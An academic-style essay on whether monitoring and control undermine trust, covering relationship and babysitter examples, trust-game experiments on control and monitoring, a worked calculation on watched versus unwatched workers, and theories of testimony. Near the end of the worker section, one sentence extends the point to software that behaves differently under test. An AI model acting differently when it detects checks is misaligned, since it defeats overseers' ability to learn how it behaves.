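Gordon's argument against the moderate thesis begins with examples in which nobody chose to watch. In one, someone trusts a very reliable relative with a task and then can't avoid seeing how it goes. Their trust may well suffer if they become suspicious and start looking for slips, but without suspicion, being able to see doesn't harm it. Similarly, a mother in bed with flu who can hear the babysitter through the floor can still trust her. Gordon therefore narrows the moderate thesis to monitoring that expresses an intention to reduce risk, which brings it close to Keren's contrast between a precaution and a training film.

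She then argues that even the narrower thesis is false. In her main example, Alice and Sam have trusted each other for ten years when Sam sends Alice a message about spending the night together that was meant for someone else. He admits to an affair of several months, and she agrees to give the relationship a chance if he ends it. Another promise from Sam would not help much, since Alice now has reason to doubt his word. Alice needs other evidence, and the couples therapists whom Gordon cites generally support some monitoring to provide it. One of them, Glass, mentions free access to the partner's phone and computer, video calls from various places, and receipts. In one of Glass's cases, the unfaithful man invited his partner to sit beside him with a book while he used the computer. These checks are meant to reduce risk, but the therapists recommend them because they think monitoring helps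 to restore trust.

Therapists also want the monitoring to end. Glass calls gradually reducing it "lengthening the string". Hertlein and her colleagues encouraged a couple to discuss how long they could tolerate the surveillance, and advise therapists to set a time limit so that one partner does not watch the other permanently. Others warn that if the monitoring isn't relaxed somewhat, the betrayed partner may become obsessed with the details of the affair.

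Gordon thinks that monitoring can help even when the person being monitored has done nothing wrong. In one example, Margot's last partner took a large sum of her money, called it a loan and disappeared. She has been seeing Aiguo for a couple of months and finds it hard to trust him, although he has given her no reason for doubt. Some checking that they both agree to might help her trust him, and later she might find it easier to believe him when he says he will pay for their weekend away. In another example, an experienced officer shadows a new CIA recruit until it is clear that she is alert and competent. Her references may be excellent, but lives depend on her work, so it is reasonable to want more evidence than usual.

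Gordon concedes that monitoring is very unlikely to repair a relationship without such things as forgiveness and changes in how the couple treat each other. She also accepts that precautionary monitoring sometimes erodes trust, and that the parents with the camera may be an example. But she denies that it always does so, and one clear exception is enough to prove her right. Her evidence is weaker for the further claim that monitoring is plausibly indispensable after an affair. It comes from therapists' recommendations and case studies, which don't show how similar couples fare without any monitoring.

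The strong thesis is harder to refute with this example, because Alice may monitor Sam first and trust him only afterwards. Gordon thinks it at least as plausible that some of Alice's trust survived, which would partly explain why she stayed and checked instead of leaving. If so, she trusts Sam to some degree to come straight home from work while also checking that he does, and her trust could grow as she checks less. Gordon suggests that Alice differs from the babysitter's employers because she also aims to restore trust by monitoring.

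That aim may make the checks easier for Sam to accept, but it is less clear that it makes them compatible with trust, since people often aim at things they do not yet have. Keren's point that trust comes in degrees seems more useful. If Alice reads Sam's messages but does not follow him to the office, she may trust him about the part of his day she does not check. Parents who check that the babysitter is in the house may likewise trust her to decide about bedtime.

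### Insurance and punishment

Some precautions deal only with what happens after a failure. If the parents insure the contents of their house, a theft will cost them less, but the babysitter will be no less likely to steal, and the parents will know no more about her. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, treats trusting as a performance with an aim. If the aim is that the babysitter should take good care of what the parents leave with her, a camera is another way of pursuing it, while insurance only limits the damage from a betrayal. So insurance ought to be easier to combine with trust than monitoring is.

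Chae (2023), in *Trust and Contingency Plans*, gives a reason for caution with the example of an engaged couple, Ben and Bianca. Soon after they decide to marry, Bianca presents Ben with an agreement requiring him to pay her a million dollars in a divorce if he is unfaithful. Chae compares the agreement to insurance, since Bianca hopes for the best but wants to be ready for the worst. Chae still thinks Ben has reason to feel hurt, because the agreement shifts the cost of a broken marriage onto him, and by making it Bianca treats her future welfare as separate from his.

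Household insurance is different because an insurance company pays, and the policy covers fires and burglars as well as babysitters. But who pays is probably not all that matters. If Bianca had privately taken out a policy against Ben's infidelity, he might still object that she was preparing for the end of the marriage before it had begun. Chae is less critical of a couple who work out together how they would divide their property, since neither is threatening or trying to outdo the other. She leaves open whether even this is consistent with an unconditional promise to stay together for life.

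Chae also discusses plans meant to keep the other person from failing. Andy is always late, so Abby gets him to promise to be on time for an expensive dinner, then adds with a friendly smile that he will pay for the meal if he isn't. Abby could say that she has only given him another reason to do what he already wants to do. Chae replies that Abby is treating Andy as "a variable to be managed". Chae draws on Berislav Marušić's idea that someone who makes a sincere promise is offering an answer to the question of whether they will do the thing. Andy cannot responsibly answer that question by consulting his record of lateness, because being on time is up to him and he has to decide to do it. Trusting him means accepting his answer. Abby instead treats his promise as one more piece of evidence to weigh along with his record.

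This seems too strict. Andy may have been sincere every time he was late, and a friend who remembers the lateness is not necessarily refusing to treat him as a responsible agent. Still, the threat has a drawback that Abby may not notice. If he arrives on time, she won't know whether he did so because he had promised or because he couldn't afford the bill.

Another of Chae's examples is about how precautions affect the person who takes them. Betty, who saw a film the night before, sits on a bus idly planning what she would do if the other passengers were out to get her. When the next passenger stands in front of her, she sees that passenger as an obstacle to her escape. Parents who watch a silent feed for signs of neglect run some risk of doing the same. If the babysitter looks at her phone for two minutes, they may think she is careless, though they would hardly have noticed if they had been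 sitting beside her.

### Lending a teenager the car

Monitoring seems especially likely to spoil therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the family car in the hope of making her more responsible. By accepting a risk, the parents give their daughter something to live up to. If they fit a tracker that reports her speed and position, they reduce the risk and perhaps also the benefit of trusting her.

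Philosophers disagree about whether the parents really trust her. Such parents are usually much less optimistic than other trustors, and Carter (2022) observes that a precise account of trust must either exclude these cases or be broadened to include them. Keren holds that trusting a person requires believing her trustworthy, but replies that this belief can be partial. Parents who expect their trust to influence their daughter presumably think that she has some goodwill and cares what they think of her, which means they already believe her trustworthy to some degree.

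He supports this with a case in which the reason for trusting someone is unrelated to whether she is trustworthy. Captain Jones badly wants his wife Anne to trust his mother. Anne wants to please him, but she has grave doubts about his mother's goodwill and no hope that she will change. Anne can act as if she trusted her mother-in-law, but it is not clear that she can actually trust her while keeping all her doubts. Keren seems right about Anne. If the car's owners have doubts as serious as hers, it would be more accurate to say, in Hieronymi's terms, that they entrust the car to their daughter than that they trust her. Entrusting it to her may still be sensible.

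The tracker affects what the parents can learn as well as what their daughter does. If they can't track her and she brings the car back undamaged at eleven, they have some evidence of how she behaves when left to herself. With a tracker, they have a much better record of the evening but less reason to expect the same when she isn't tracked.

### Control before and after a mistake

In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) distinguish two functions of control. "Pushing or influencing" control is meant to prevent violations and mistakes, while control for "safety, correction, or adjustment" is meant to prevent failure or damage after one has occurred. A camera can serve the first purpose if the babysitter knows about it, and the second if someone can act on the pictures.

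| Arrangement | What the parents can see | What they can prevent | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | How the children and the house are when they return | Nothing while they are out | The babysitter's care and skill |
| Hidden camera, recording viewed the next day | What she did when she thought she was alone | Nothing that evening, though they can stop employing her | Her care and skill that evening, and a camera that works |
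| Camera she knows about, recording viewed the next day | What she did when she knew they might look | Lapses that she would risk only in private | Her wish to look good on film, as well as her skill |
| Camera she knows about, live feed, neighbour on call | The same, as it happens | Those lapses, and some of the harm from others | The connection, their own attention and the neighbour |

A hidden camera lets parents confirm what happened but gives them almost no control over the evening. A camera that the babysitter knows about gives them more control, but they learn less about her. Suppose that ten of every hundred babysitters are careless, and that a careless one leaves the children unattended on half of the evenings when she thinks she is unobserved. Hidden cameras would catch five of the hundred on the first evening. Five of the 95 who passed would also be careless, so the chance that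 a babysitter who passed is careless would fall from 10% to about 5%. Now suppose that all the babysitters know about the cameras and that the careless ones behave well while the cameras are on. All hundred pass, and the chance that any one of them is careless is still 10%. The children are safer that evening, and the parents can confirm that it went well, but they have no better idea of what would happen without a camera.

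The figures are invented, and in practice some careless babysitters would forget about the camera and give themselves away. But the example gives another reason to reduce the checks gradually after an affair. Sam knows that Alice is checking, so two clean months mainly show how he behaves when she checks. His willingness to accept the checks is some evidence of his intentions, and each reduction lets her find out how he behaves with fewer checks.

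*Trust and control* separates trust in a person's own willingness and competence from the overall trust needed to rely on what they do. Control conflicts with the narrower kind, because the more one controls people, the less one depends on their unprompted good conduct. But control can also make up for a shortage of that kind, so Castelfranchi and Falcone do not conclude that control and trust are simply opposed. The parents may not trust a new babysitter enough to go out without a camera, yet trust her enough to go out with one running. The strong thesis is then roughly true of their trust in her good conduct, though they have enough trust overall to leave the children with her.

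Control can also make the trustee more or less reliable, and so give the trustor more or less reason to trust. A babysitter who knows about the camera may take more care, or she may resent it and do only what shows up on film. Correction has mixed effects too. If the parents see her struggling with a bottle and ring to explain how it works, she becomes better at the job and they have more reason to rely on her next time. If they ring every ten minutes, she may learn to wait for instructions and be less use to them when the connection fails. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) describe similarly mixed effects in their review of research on control and trust in organisations. When organisations combine the two well, people understand the standards better and are confident that they will benefit from meeting them, so they work harder. But some forms of control may undermine trust. Economists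 have used laboratory games to test whether control reduces people's effort.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control requires new trust elsewhere, whatever it does to the babysitter. The parents need to trust the means of control, such as the camera's battery, connection and position. They also need to trust the controller. If they watch the feed themselves, they rely on their own attention through a three-hour dinner, and if they pay a firm to watch it, they rely on employees who can now see into their home. They need the babysitter to respond to the camera as they expect, and not to take the children into a room without one. If they see something alarming, they depend on a neighbour or the police to get there in time.

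This may still be a good exchange, because some of these things are easier to check than a stranger's character. The parents can test the camera before they leave by walking past it, and they can ask the neighbour whether she will be at home. Without such checks, the camera is just a different thing to depend on and doesn't give them better grounds for confidence. During the evening, a frozen picture of a quiet nursery looks just like a live one, so the parents may have to ring the babysitter and ask her to wave at the camera to check that the picture is live.

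## Laboratory games in which one player may control another

Economists study control in the laboratory by paying people small sums to play a game with a stranger and changing one rule at a time. This lets them compare similar games with and without control, whereas parents can't repeat the same evening with and without a camera. The games reduce trust to an amount of money, which loses much of what Baier and Hawley described, but researchers can measure what a player gains or loses by controlling another.

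### Sending money to a stranger

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced what is now usually called the trust game, from which most of this work descends. A sender has $10 and may pass any part of it to a recipient. The experimenters triple whatever the sender passes, and the recipient decides how much of the tripled sum to return. If both players care only about money, the recipient will return nothing, and a sender who foresees this will send nothing.

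The players interacted only once, under a double-blind procedure that kept their decisions anonymous. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that this rules out things other than trust that might sustain investment, such as a reputation to protect. The design also excluded contracts and threats of punishment. Senders therefore had no control after sending the money, but they found out exactly how much came back.

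According to *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018), senders passed an average of $5.16 and got back $4.66. The average sender would have been 50 cents better off keeping everything. But recipients varied a great deal in how much they returned. *Reciprocal Motives* reports that 28 of the 32 senders passed more than a dollar, and that 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent. Colin Camerer later surveyed such experiments and put the return to trust at around zero. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that people who regarded sending purely as an investment would repeatedly be making bad investments. They suggest that social preferences and internalised norms may explain why people send money anyway.

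The amount sent in the game may not measure trust alone, because a sender may simply want the other player to have some of the money. James Cox tested this in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (2004) by running a version in which recipients could return nothing. Senders passed about $3.60 on average, compared with about $6 in the ordinary game. On those figures, only about two-fifths of the money sent in the ordinary game reflects hope of getting something back.

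Other experimenters have found much the same sending and returning as Berg and her colleagues. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Ortmann and colleagues (2000), who varied the presentation and prompted players to reason strategically. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin (2011) pooled 162 runs of the game with more than 23,000 players. Senders passed about half their money, and recipients returned about 37% of what they had available. A sender whose money triples breaks even when a third of it comes back, so this return is slightly better than Camerer's estimate.

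The evidence is less consistent for a second treatment, in which Berg and her colleagues showed players a history of earlier play and found a stronger relationship between trust and reciprocity. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, which replicated and extended that treatment, found that behaviour became more uniform, but the patterns were weaker and more mixed than in the original.

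### Risk from a person and risk from chance

A sender may lose money and may also be let down by another person. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tried to separate these risks in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). A player chose between a sure payoff of 10 and a gamble that paid 15 if it went well and 8 if it went badly. In one version, a second player decided the result, either taking 15 as well or taking 22 and leaving the first player with 8. In another version, chance decided between the same pairs of payoffs. Everyone stated the lowest probability of the good result at which they would accept the gamble.

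Someone who cared only about the average payoff would accept any probability above two-sevenths, or about 29%. On average, players required a probability of at least 32% when chance decided the outcome and 54% when another person did. The second player's possible payoffs were the same in both versions, so they don't explain the difference. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the extra reluctance betrayal aversion. They and their colleagues later reported it in six countries, including Brazil, Oman and the United States.

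However, stating a minimum probability is an unfamiliar task, and some players may have treated it as a demand on untrustworthy strangers, though it could not affect what the strangers did. Simone Quercia (2016) tested a version that was easier to understand. Players made fewer mistakes, but the gap between people and chance was about the same size.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning dispute the finding of betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal Aversion versus Principled Trustfulness* (2012), they told players the odds and asked whether they would take the risk. When the odds were poor, players were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as trustworthy even when they expect to lose. The two methods may draw on different feelings, since refusing to trust someone is a snub, while asking for a 54% chance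 doesn't insult anyone. It therefore seems too early to treat betrayal aversion as a general fact about trust.

If it exists, it gives people a reason to want control that has little to do with results. At a 40% chance of success, a player with the average thresholds would accept the gamble from a machine and refuse it from a person. The same player might pay for a guard or a contract that didn't improve the odds, if it made a loss feel less like betrayal.

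### Imposing a minimum

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one player restrict another's choice. An agent had 120 points and chose how many to transfer to a principal, who started with none and received two points for each one transferred. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment, and roughly 70 pairs of students in Zurich played each treatment. Agents stated what they would transfer with and without the minimum, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare two answers from the same person.

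A selfish agent transfers nothing without a minimum, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one. But when the principal could impose a minimum of 5, agents transferred an average of 25.1 points if the principal left them free and 12.2 if the principal imposed it. When the minimum was 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. When it was 20, they were nearly equal, because the higher minimum made up for most of what the generous agents withheld.

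Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. When the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10, agents transferred considerably more than when the principal chose it. This supports Keren's suggestion that precautions do harm by revealing a lack of trust. A babysitter might resent a camera less if her agency required one in every house.

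Later studies suggest that the hidden costs of control are smaller than the original results indicated. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 in four samples totaling 476 students. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Some agents gave less under control, but usually not enough to make control significantly less effective. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that hidden costs were lower when the minimum protected money that already belonged to the principal, or when it didn't single out one agent.

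Whether a minimum raises the average transfer depends on its size and on the people it applies to. Suppose that selfish agents transfer nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, while generous agents transfer 30 when free and 20 when controlled, whatever the minimum. A minimum of 5 gains five points from each selfish agent and loses ten from each generous one, so it raises the average only if more than two-thirds of the agents are selfish. A minimum of 10 does so if more than half are selfish, and a minimum of 20 if more than a third are. These numbers are invented, but the example may help explain why weak control did worst in Zurich and why results might differ with other groups of students.

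People differ in this way at work too. The Innovation Growth Lab summarises a field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) that varied how often an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees behaved as "rational cheaters", who shirk more when they are less likely to be caught. A substantial proportion did not respond to changes in monitoring at all, so monitoring them more would add expense without changing their behaviour. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general.

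Leaders who rarely check on people may also earn their goodwill by letting them cheat. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) had participants report their own performance, which they could exaggerate for money, to a leader who could check the report. Participants thought that leaders who checked less often were more moral, trustworthy and competent, and invested more in them in a later trust game. But a second study found this benefit when the cheating was collaborative, and not when it came at the leader's expense. At least some of this trust was therefore trust between accomplices, with someone else paying for the exaggerated reports.

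### The worker whom the supervisor watched

A minimum also makes it harder to learn what an agent is like. A principal who imposes a minimum of 10 is sure of getting 10 points, but if the agent transfers exactly that, the principal can't tell whether the agent is selfish or intended to give 25 and took offence at the minimum. A principal who leaves the choice free and receives 25 knows that the agent was willing to give it.

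Lloyd Strickland studied a similar problem long before economists took up these games. In his *Surveillance and Trust* (1958), participants supervised two subordinates, who were really part of the set-up. Pfeffer explains in *Learning Corner With Jeffrey Pfeffer* that Strickland randomly assigned each supervisor to watch one of the two more closely. The subordinates produced similar results, but when supervisors could choose whom to watch on a second task, they chose the one they had already been watching and trusted the other more.

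Pfeffer says the supervisors assumed this subordinate was less trustworthy only because they had been observing him. That is a little unfair to them because, as with the babysitters, good conduct while being watched is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than good conduct in private. A simple calculation shows how much weaker it can be.

### Five successes

Suppose 60% of workers are honest. Honest workers deliver 95% of the time, whether or not anyone is watching. Dishonest workers deliver 90% of the time when someone is watching and 40% of the time when they think nobody will check.

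Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers are honest, 400 are dishonest, and each has five jobs to do. About 464 of the honest workers will deliver all five, since each job has a 0.95 chance of being delivered and 0.95⁵ is about 0.774. If a supervisor watches every job, about 236 of the dishonest workers will also deliver all five. Of these 700 workers, 464 are honest, or about 66%, so watching a worker deliver five times raises the probability that the worker is honest only from 60% to 66%.

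If nobody watches and the supervisor learns the results afterwards, only about four of the 400 dishonest workers will have a perfect record, so a worker with a perfect record has about a 99% chance of being honest.

The general rule multiplies the odds of honesty by a ratio for each success:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an honest worker delivers ÷ chance that a dishonest worker delivers)

The odds of honesty start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A watched success multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and an unwatched one by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. One unwatched success is therefore as strong evidence as sixteen watched ones. A supervisor who always watched would need 78 successes in a row to reach 99%. Failures are more informative than successes in both conditions. One watched failure lowers the probability of honesty from 60% to about 43%, and one unwatched failure lowers it to about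 11%.

Strickland's supervisors were in this position with two workers at once. If both workers deliver five times, a supervisor should think it 99% likely that the unwatched worker is honest and 66% likely that the watched one is. If she can watch only one of them on the next job, she should choose the same one again. But she should not trust him less than she did at the start, because his record counts slightly in his favour. The arrangement is still unfair to him, because he was watched first only by chance and, as Pfeffer notes, a worker under constant watch can never show that he is trustworthy.

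### The opposite mistake

People often don't allow enough for the effect of watching someone on that person's behaviour. Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) found that people who saw a partner cooperate under a contract attributed the cooperation to the contract, much as the calculation recommends. Schweitzer and colleagues found the reverse in repeated trust games. For the first of four studies, they recruited 182 participants at a large university in the north-eastern United States and paired them anonymously for many rounds. In each round, the trustor could pass up to five points, and the trustee received four times the number passed. In monitored rounds, trustors learned how much the trustee returned. In the other rounds, they found out only at the end of the experiment.

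Some trustees knew in advance which rounds their partner would see. They complied when they expected to be monitored and exploited the trustor when they did not. Schweitzer and colleagues call doing what the other person wants "compliance" when that person can observe it and retaliate, and "trustworthiness" when that person can't. The trustors failed to anticipate that trustees would act differently when unmonitored. They took the compliance they saw as a sign of trustworthiness, so they trusted their partners in the rounds they couldn't see.

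In the worker example, a supervisor who watches everyone gets 93% of jobs done, because 60% of workers deliver 95% of the time and 40% deliver 90% of the time. If she mistakes five watched successes for proof of good character and stops watching, she may expect the rate to stay at 93%, but it will fall to about 76% because a third of the workers with perfect records are dishonest.

It isn't clear why Strickland's supervisors discounted what they had watched while these trustors gave it too much credit. Schweitzer and colleagues note, among other differences, that Strickland's participants compared two fictitious employees, while theirs dealt with one real partner for real money. Perhaps seeing an unwatched worker do equally well reminds a supervisor that being watched affects how people work. Someone with a single partner has no such comparison and must imagine how the partner would behave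 unwatched.

One remedy is to keep the timing of checks secret. When trustees cannot tell which rounds the trustor will see, those rounds are a fair sample of all rounds. Schweitzer and colleagues mention that supervisors in most call centres listen to only a small fraction of calls. That fraction can be quite informative if the operators don't know which calls are heard. Suppose that dishonest workers deliver 70% of the time under secret checks, with the other figures unchanged.

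| What the worker knows | Dishonest workers deliver | All workers deliver | Probability of honesty after five known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching every job | 90% | 93% | 66% |
| Someone may check any job | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Nothing of the later check | 40% | 73% | 99% |

Watching every job gets the most work done but reveals the least about the workers, while more than a quarter of the jobs fail under the arrangement that reveals the most. A supervisor who needs every job done should watch them all and accept that she is learning little about character. If she wants to know whom she can leave alone next year, it may be reasonable to accept some failures now. Secret checks are also hard to repeat, because workers who discover one will expect more. The same reasoning applies to any trustee that can detect checks, including software that behaves differently under test.

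### What strangers playing for small sums leave out

The games remove reputation and shared history to control for them, so researchers can't use the games to measure how much of ordinary trust depends on either. The recipient in a trust game also hasn't promised anything. On Hawley's account, a sender who has received no commitment, even an implicit one, has only relied on the recipient rather than trusted them. A sender who loses five dollars may be annoyed, but we can learn little from that about how a patient feels about a careless surgeon. We also can't learn much about whether people would accept a gamble with a child at stake from their willingness to gamble a few dollars.

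Control in the laboratory is also unusually reliable. Falk and Kosfeld's minimum always held, and Schweitzer's trustors never received a false report of what their partner returned. The hidden costs in these games therefore come only from the agent's reaction, not from the failures in the means of control that Castelfranchi and Falcone warned about.

Research in organisations covers longer relationships than laboratory games do, but it usually can't assign control at random. *Trust and Control Interrelations*, a review by Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, found no consistent evidence that trust and formal control substitute for each other. Costa's study of work teams found less monitoring of colleagues where members trusted each other more, as one would expect if trust and control were substitutes. But clear rules can also give people a track record on which to base trust, and trust can make people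 more willing to accept control by making them less suspicious of its purpose. In a study of Turkish pharmacies and their suppliers, Şengün and Wasti found that formal control substituted for trust, while shared norms and goals complemented it.

The calculation about workers is also limited because it assumes that each worker is either honest or dishonest and stays that way. That may be reasonable for an hour in a laboratory, but over several years a worker might come to share the standards that a supervisor at first had to enforce, or lose interest in them because nobody trusted him to meet them on his own.

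## Asking a stranger the way: trust in what one is told

A traveller comes to a crossroads in a town he doesn't know and asks a passer-by the way to the station. She points left and walks on. He can't control whether she knows the way or is telling the truth, and with a train to catch he can't check before he sets off. Unlike the recipient in a trust game, she has almost nothing to gain by letting him down. But her word is his only source for what he now believes about the town. Philosophers call this kind of source testimony, a term they use for casual remarks as well as sworn statements in court.

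A traveller whom a stranger tells to go left could do so without believing her. If three roads lead on from the crossroads and he knows nothing about any of them, even a poor informant is better than a guess. Guy Longworth, in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012), compares accepting someone's word on such grounds to an example of Kant's. A doctor has to treat a patient who is in danger but doesn't know what the illness is. He judges from the symptoms that it is consumption because he can think of nothing better. He has good reason to act on this judgement, though he realises another doctor might do better. Most people who ask the way seem to end up with more than the doctor has. They would say they know where the station is, because someone told them. Philosophers disagree about what entitles them to say so.

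### Hume's answer and Coady's objection

Hume granted that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but he thought that people should believe witnesses only because they have generally found from experience that reports match the facts. This view is now called reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, for thinking that what the speaker says is reliable, and must have no good evidence that the statement is false.

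In the simplest version, called global reductionism, the traveller reasons that the stranger said "left", that most of what people say is true, and that the station is therefore probably on the left. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked how anyone could establish that most of what people say is true. Someone might confirm what Alice said by asking Bill, but would then need grounds for trusting Bill. If Carly vouches for Bill, somebody must vouch for Carly, and the chain either leads back to Alice or never ends.

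People can check some reports by looking. If the stranger says that the café is open, the traveller can try the door. He is therefore better off than Roxanne, who only ever compared her petrol gauge with itself. Coady replies that such checks are too few. To find out whether testimony is generally reliable, a person would have to confirm a good sample of what others have said about history, medicine, biology and distant places, and nobody has the time or the means. If global reductionism were correct, hardly anyone would be justified in believing what they are told.

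The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker is a reductionist, but she thinks the global version addresses the wrong question. People are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics, so an overall figure for the reliability of testimony would be of little use. In her view, called local reductionism, the hearer only has to assess this speaker on this subject. If a friend announces a new puppy, the hearer can go and see it. After checking a few such announcements, the hearer has a record of the friend's reliability that doesn't depend on anyone else's word, which avoids Coady's circle.

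Fricker holds that adults need reasons to believe what they are told. This works well for friends, but a traveller who asks a woman at a crossroads for directions has never met her. Several philosophers have used his situation as a counterexample, because he seems justified in believing her even though he knows next to nothing about her and may not know whether people in this town answer such questions honestly. Another objection is that three-year-olds learn a great deal from their parents without having lived long enough to check whether they are reliable. Fricker makes an exception for young children, who she says may simply believe what they are told. The exception is sensible, but it weakens her position, because adults judge speakers by what they know about people, places and words, and they accepted much of this on trust when they were small.

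### A default right to believe

Anti-reductionists say that the traveller needs no positive reason to believe what he is told. He is entitled to believe it by default, unless he has reason to doubt it. If the stranger is giggling with her friends, or points out to sea, he should ask someone else.

Reid defended a view of this kind against Hume. He thought that nature, or God, had given people a disposition to tell the truth and another to believe what they hear, along with some sense of when not to believe it. People use their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought testimony needed no such proof either. The American philosopher Tyler Burge derives the entitlement from the nature of reason instead. He argues that an intelligible statement appears to come from a rational being, and that reason is a guide to truth, so a hearer may accept the statement unless there is a reason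 not to.

Coady also argued that testimony as a whole could not be radically mistaken. Gelfert (2019), in *Beyond the 'null setting'*, traces this argument to Donald Davidson's work on how an outsider could interpret an unknown language. Roughly, the outsider has to match what people say to what is going on around them, which would be impossible if those people's reports were nearly all false. Gelfert finds Coady's use of Davidson problematic. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives a traveller little reason to trust a stranger, because people could speak truly often enough to be understood and still be bad at giving directions.

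Critics of the default entitlement say that it permits gullibility. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, someone sees aliens drop a notebook and reads in it, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against this, but has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, or even whether the notebook is a diary or a novel. It would be silly to believe it, although the finder seems to have the same default entitlement as the traveller. An anti-reductionist could limit the entitlement to what humans say, but then it begins to look as if the traveller is relying on what he knows about human beings, as reductionists say he must.

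Lackey herself takes a middle position, on which hearer and speaker both contribute to the justification. The hearer needs some reasons that don't come from testimony, but only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The rest of the justification comes from the speaker's reliability. The traveller, unlike the finder of the notebook, meets the first condition because he knows a little about how people behave in towns, but he meets the second only if the woman he asked is reliable. Two travellers could therefore have the same evidence, and only the one who happened to ask a reliable person would be justified. That may seem unfair to the other, but McDowell's view of practical knowledge has a similar result, since whether the carbon copier knows what he is doing depends partly on the carbon paper.

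Lackey is interested in the reliability of what speakers say, which can differ from the reliability of what they believe. She imagines Stella, a creationist who teaches her pupils, as the textbooks do, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe it, but Lackey argues that the children can come to know it from her. A hearer can also fail to gain knowledge from a speaker who has it. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. When Kevin says truthfully that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have done so even if he had massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey denies that Quinn knows about the move. So even a hearer with a generous default right to believe what they are told has to be capable of noticing when something is wrong.

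### The telephone bill

Coady illustrated his view with a call to his telephone company about a missing bill. A stranger told him that he owed $165, due on 15 June, and he believed it without considering whether the speaker was reliable. But he mentioned in passing that the sum was within tolerable limits and that nothing in the answers was hesitant or suspicious. On Fricker's account, a hearer "must always be scrutinising the speaker for telltale signs" of insincerity or incompetence, and she thought these remarks showed that Coady had been doing so.

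Few people are aware of this scrutiny, so Fricker allows that it may be automatic and unconscious. Gelfert objects that a critical assessment must use standards the assessor can examine, which rules out processes that never reach consciousness. The concession also weakens Fricker's contrast between testimony and perception. Seeing a bus involves much unconscious processing too, yet she doesn't conclude that people must have reasons for trusting their eyes.

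Tim Kenyon noticed that Coady's description obscures the evidence he had from ringing the telephone company. Whoever answered worked there and presumably had access to his account, which mattered far more than the person's name or tone of voice. Kenyon uses the same idea to defend local reductionism in the case of the stranger. The traveller probably didn't stop the first person he saw. If he passed over a man with a suitcase and a guidebook and chose a woman carrying her shopping home, he had already used some evidence about who would know the way. Choosing whom to ask is nearly the only control he has, and it also improves his evidence.

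Jonathan Adler proposed studying testimony in what he called the "null setting", where a speaker makes a brief statement and the hearer has no corroboration and no special knowledge of the speaker. The speaker must not be an acknowledged expert or have a professional duty to be accurate. Coady's telephone call fails this last condition. Gelfert points out that asking a stranger the way is almost the only everyday situation that comes close to meeting all the conditions, which is one reason philosophers return to it. He argues that readers fill in the missing details from their own experience, so the example reveals their disagreements without settling them. Even Fricker describes her intuitions about testimony as "wildly volatile". It seems odd to ask whether people need reasons to believe a speaker after removing nearly everything that normally gives them such reasons.

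### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have tested whether scrutinizing a speaker helps people detect lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

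If 90% of the strangers whom travellers ask are honest, and travellers judge them as accurately as the people in these experiments did, the results for 1,000 strangers would be as follows.

| | Seem honest | Seem dishonest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strangers | 549 | 351 | 900 |
| Lying strangers | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Share who are honest | 91% | 88% | 90% |

A favourable impression raises the probability that the stranger is honest from 90% to about 91%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 88%. A traveller who went by his impressions would judge 596 of the 1,000 strangers correctly, while one who believed everybody would judge 900 correctly. The first traveller would avoid 47 liars but turn away 351 honest people. He also couldn't detect honest mistakes this way, because a woman who sincerely directs him to a station that closed last year will show no signs of lying.

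According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber use findings from social psychology to argue against reductionism. If hearers need to be good at noticing signs of falsehood but are not, they have much less justification for believing what they are told than reductionists suppose. Dan Sperber, Paul Harris and others have argued from other evidence that people are better at noticing these signs than the objection assumes.

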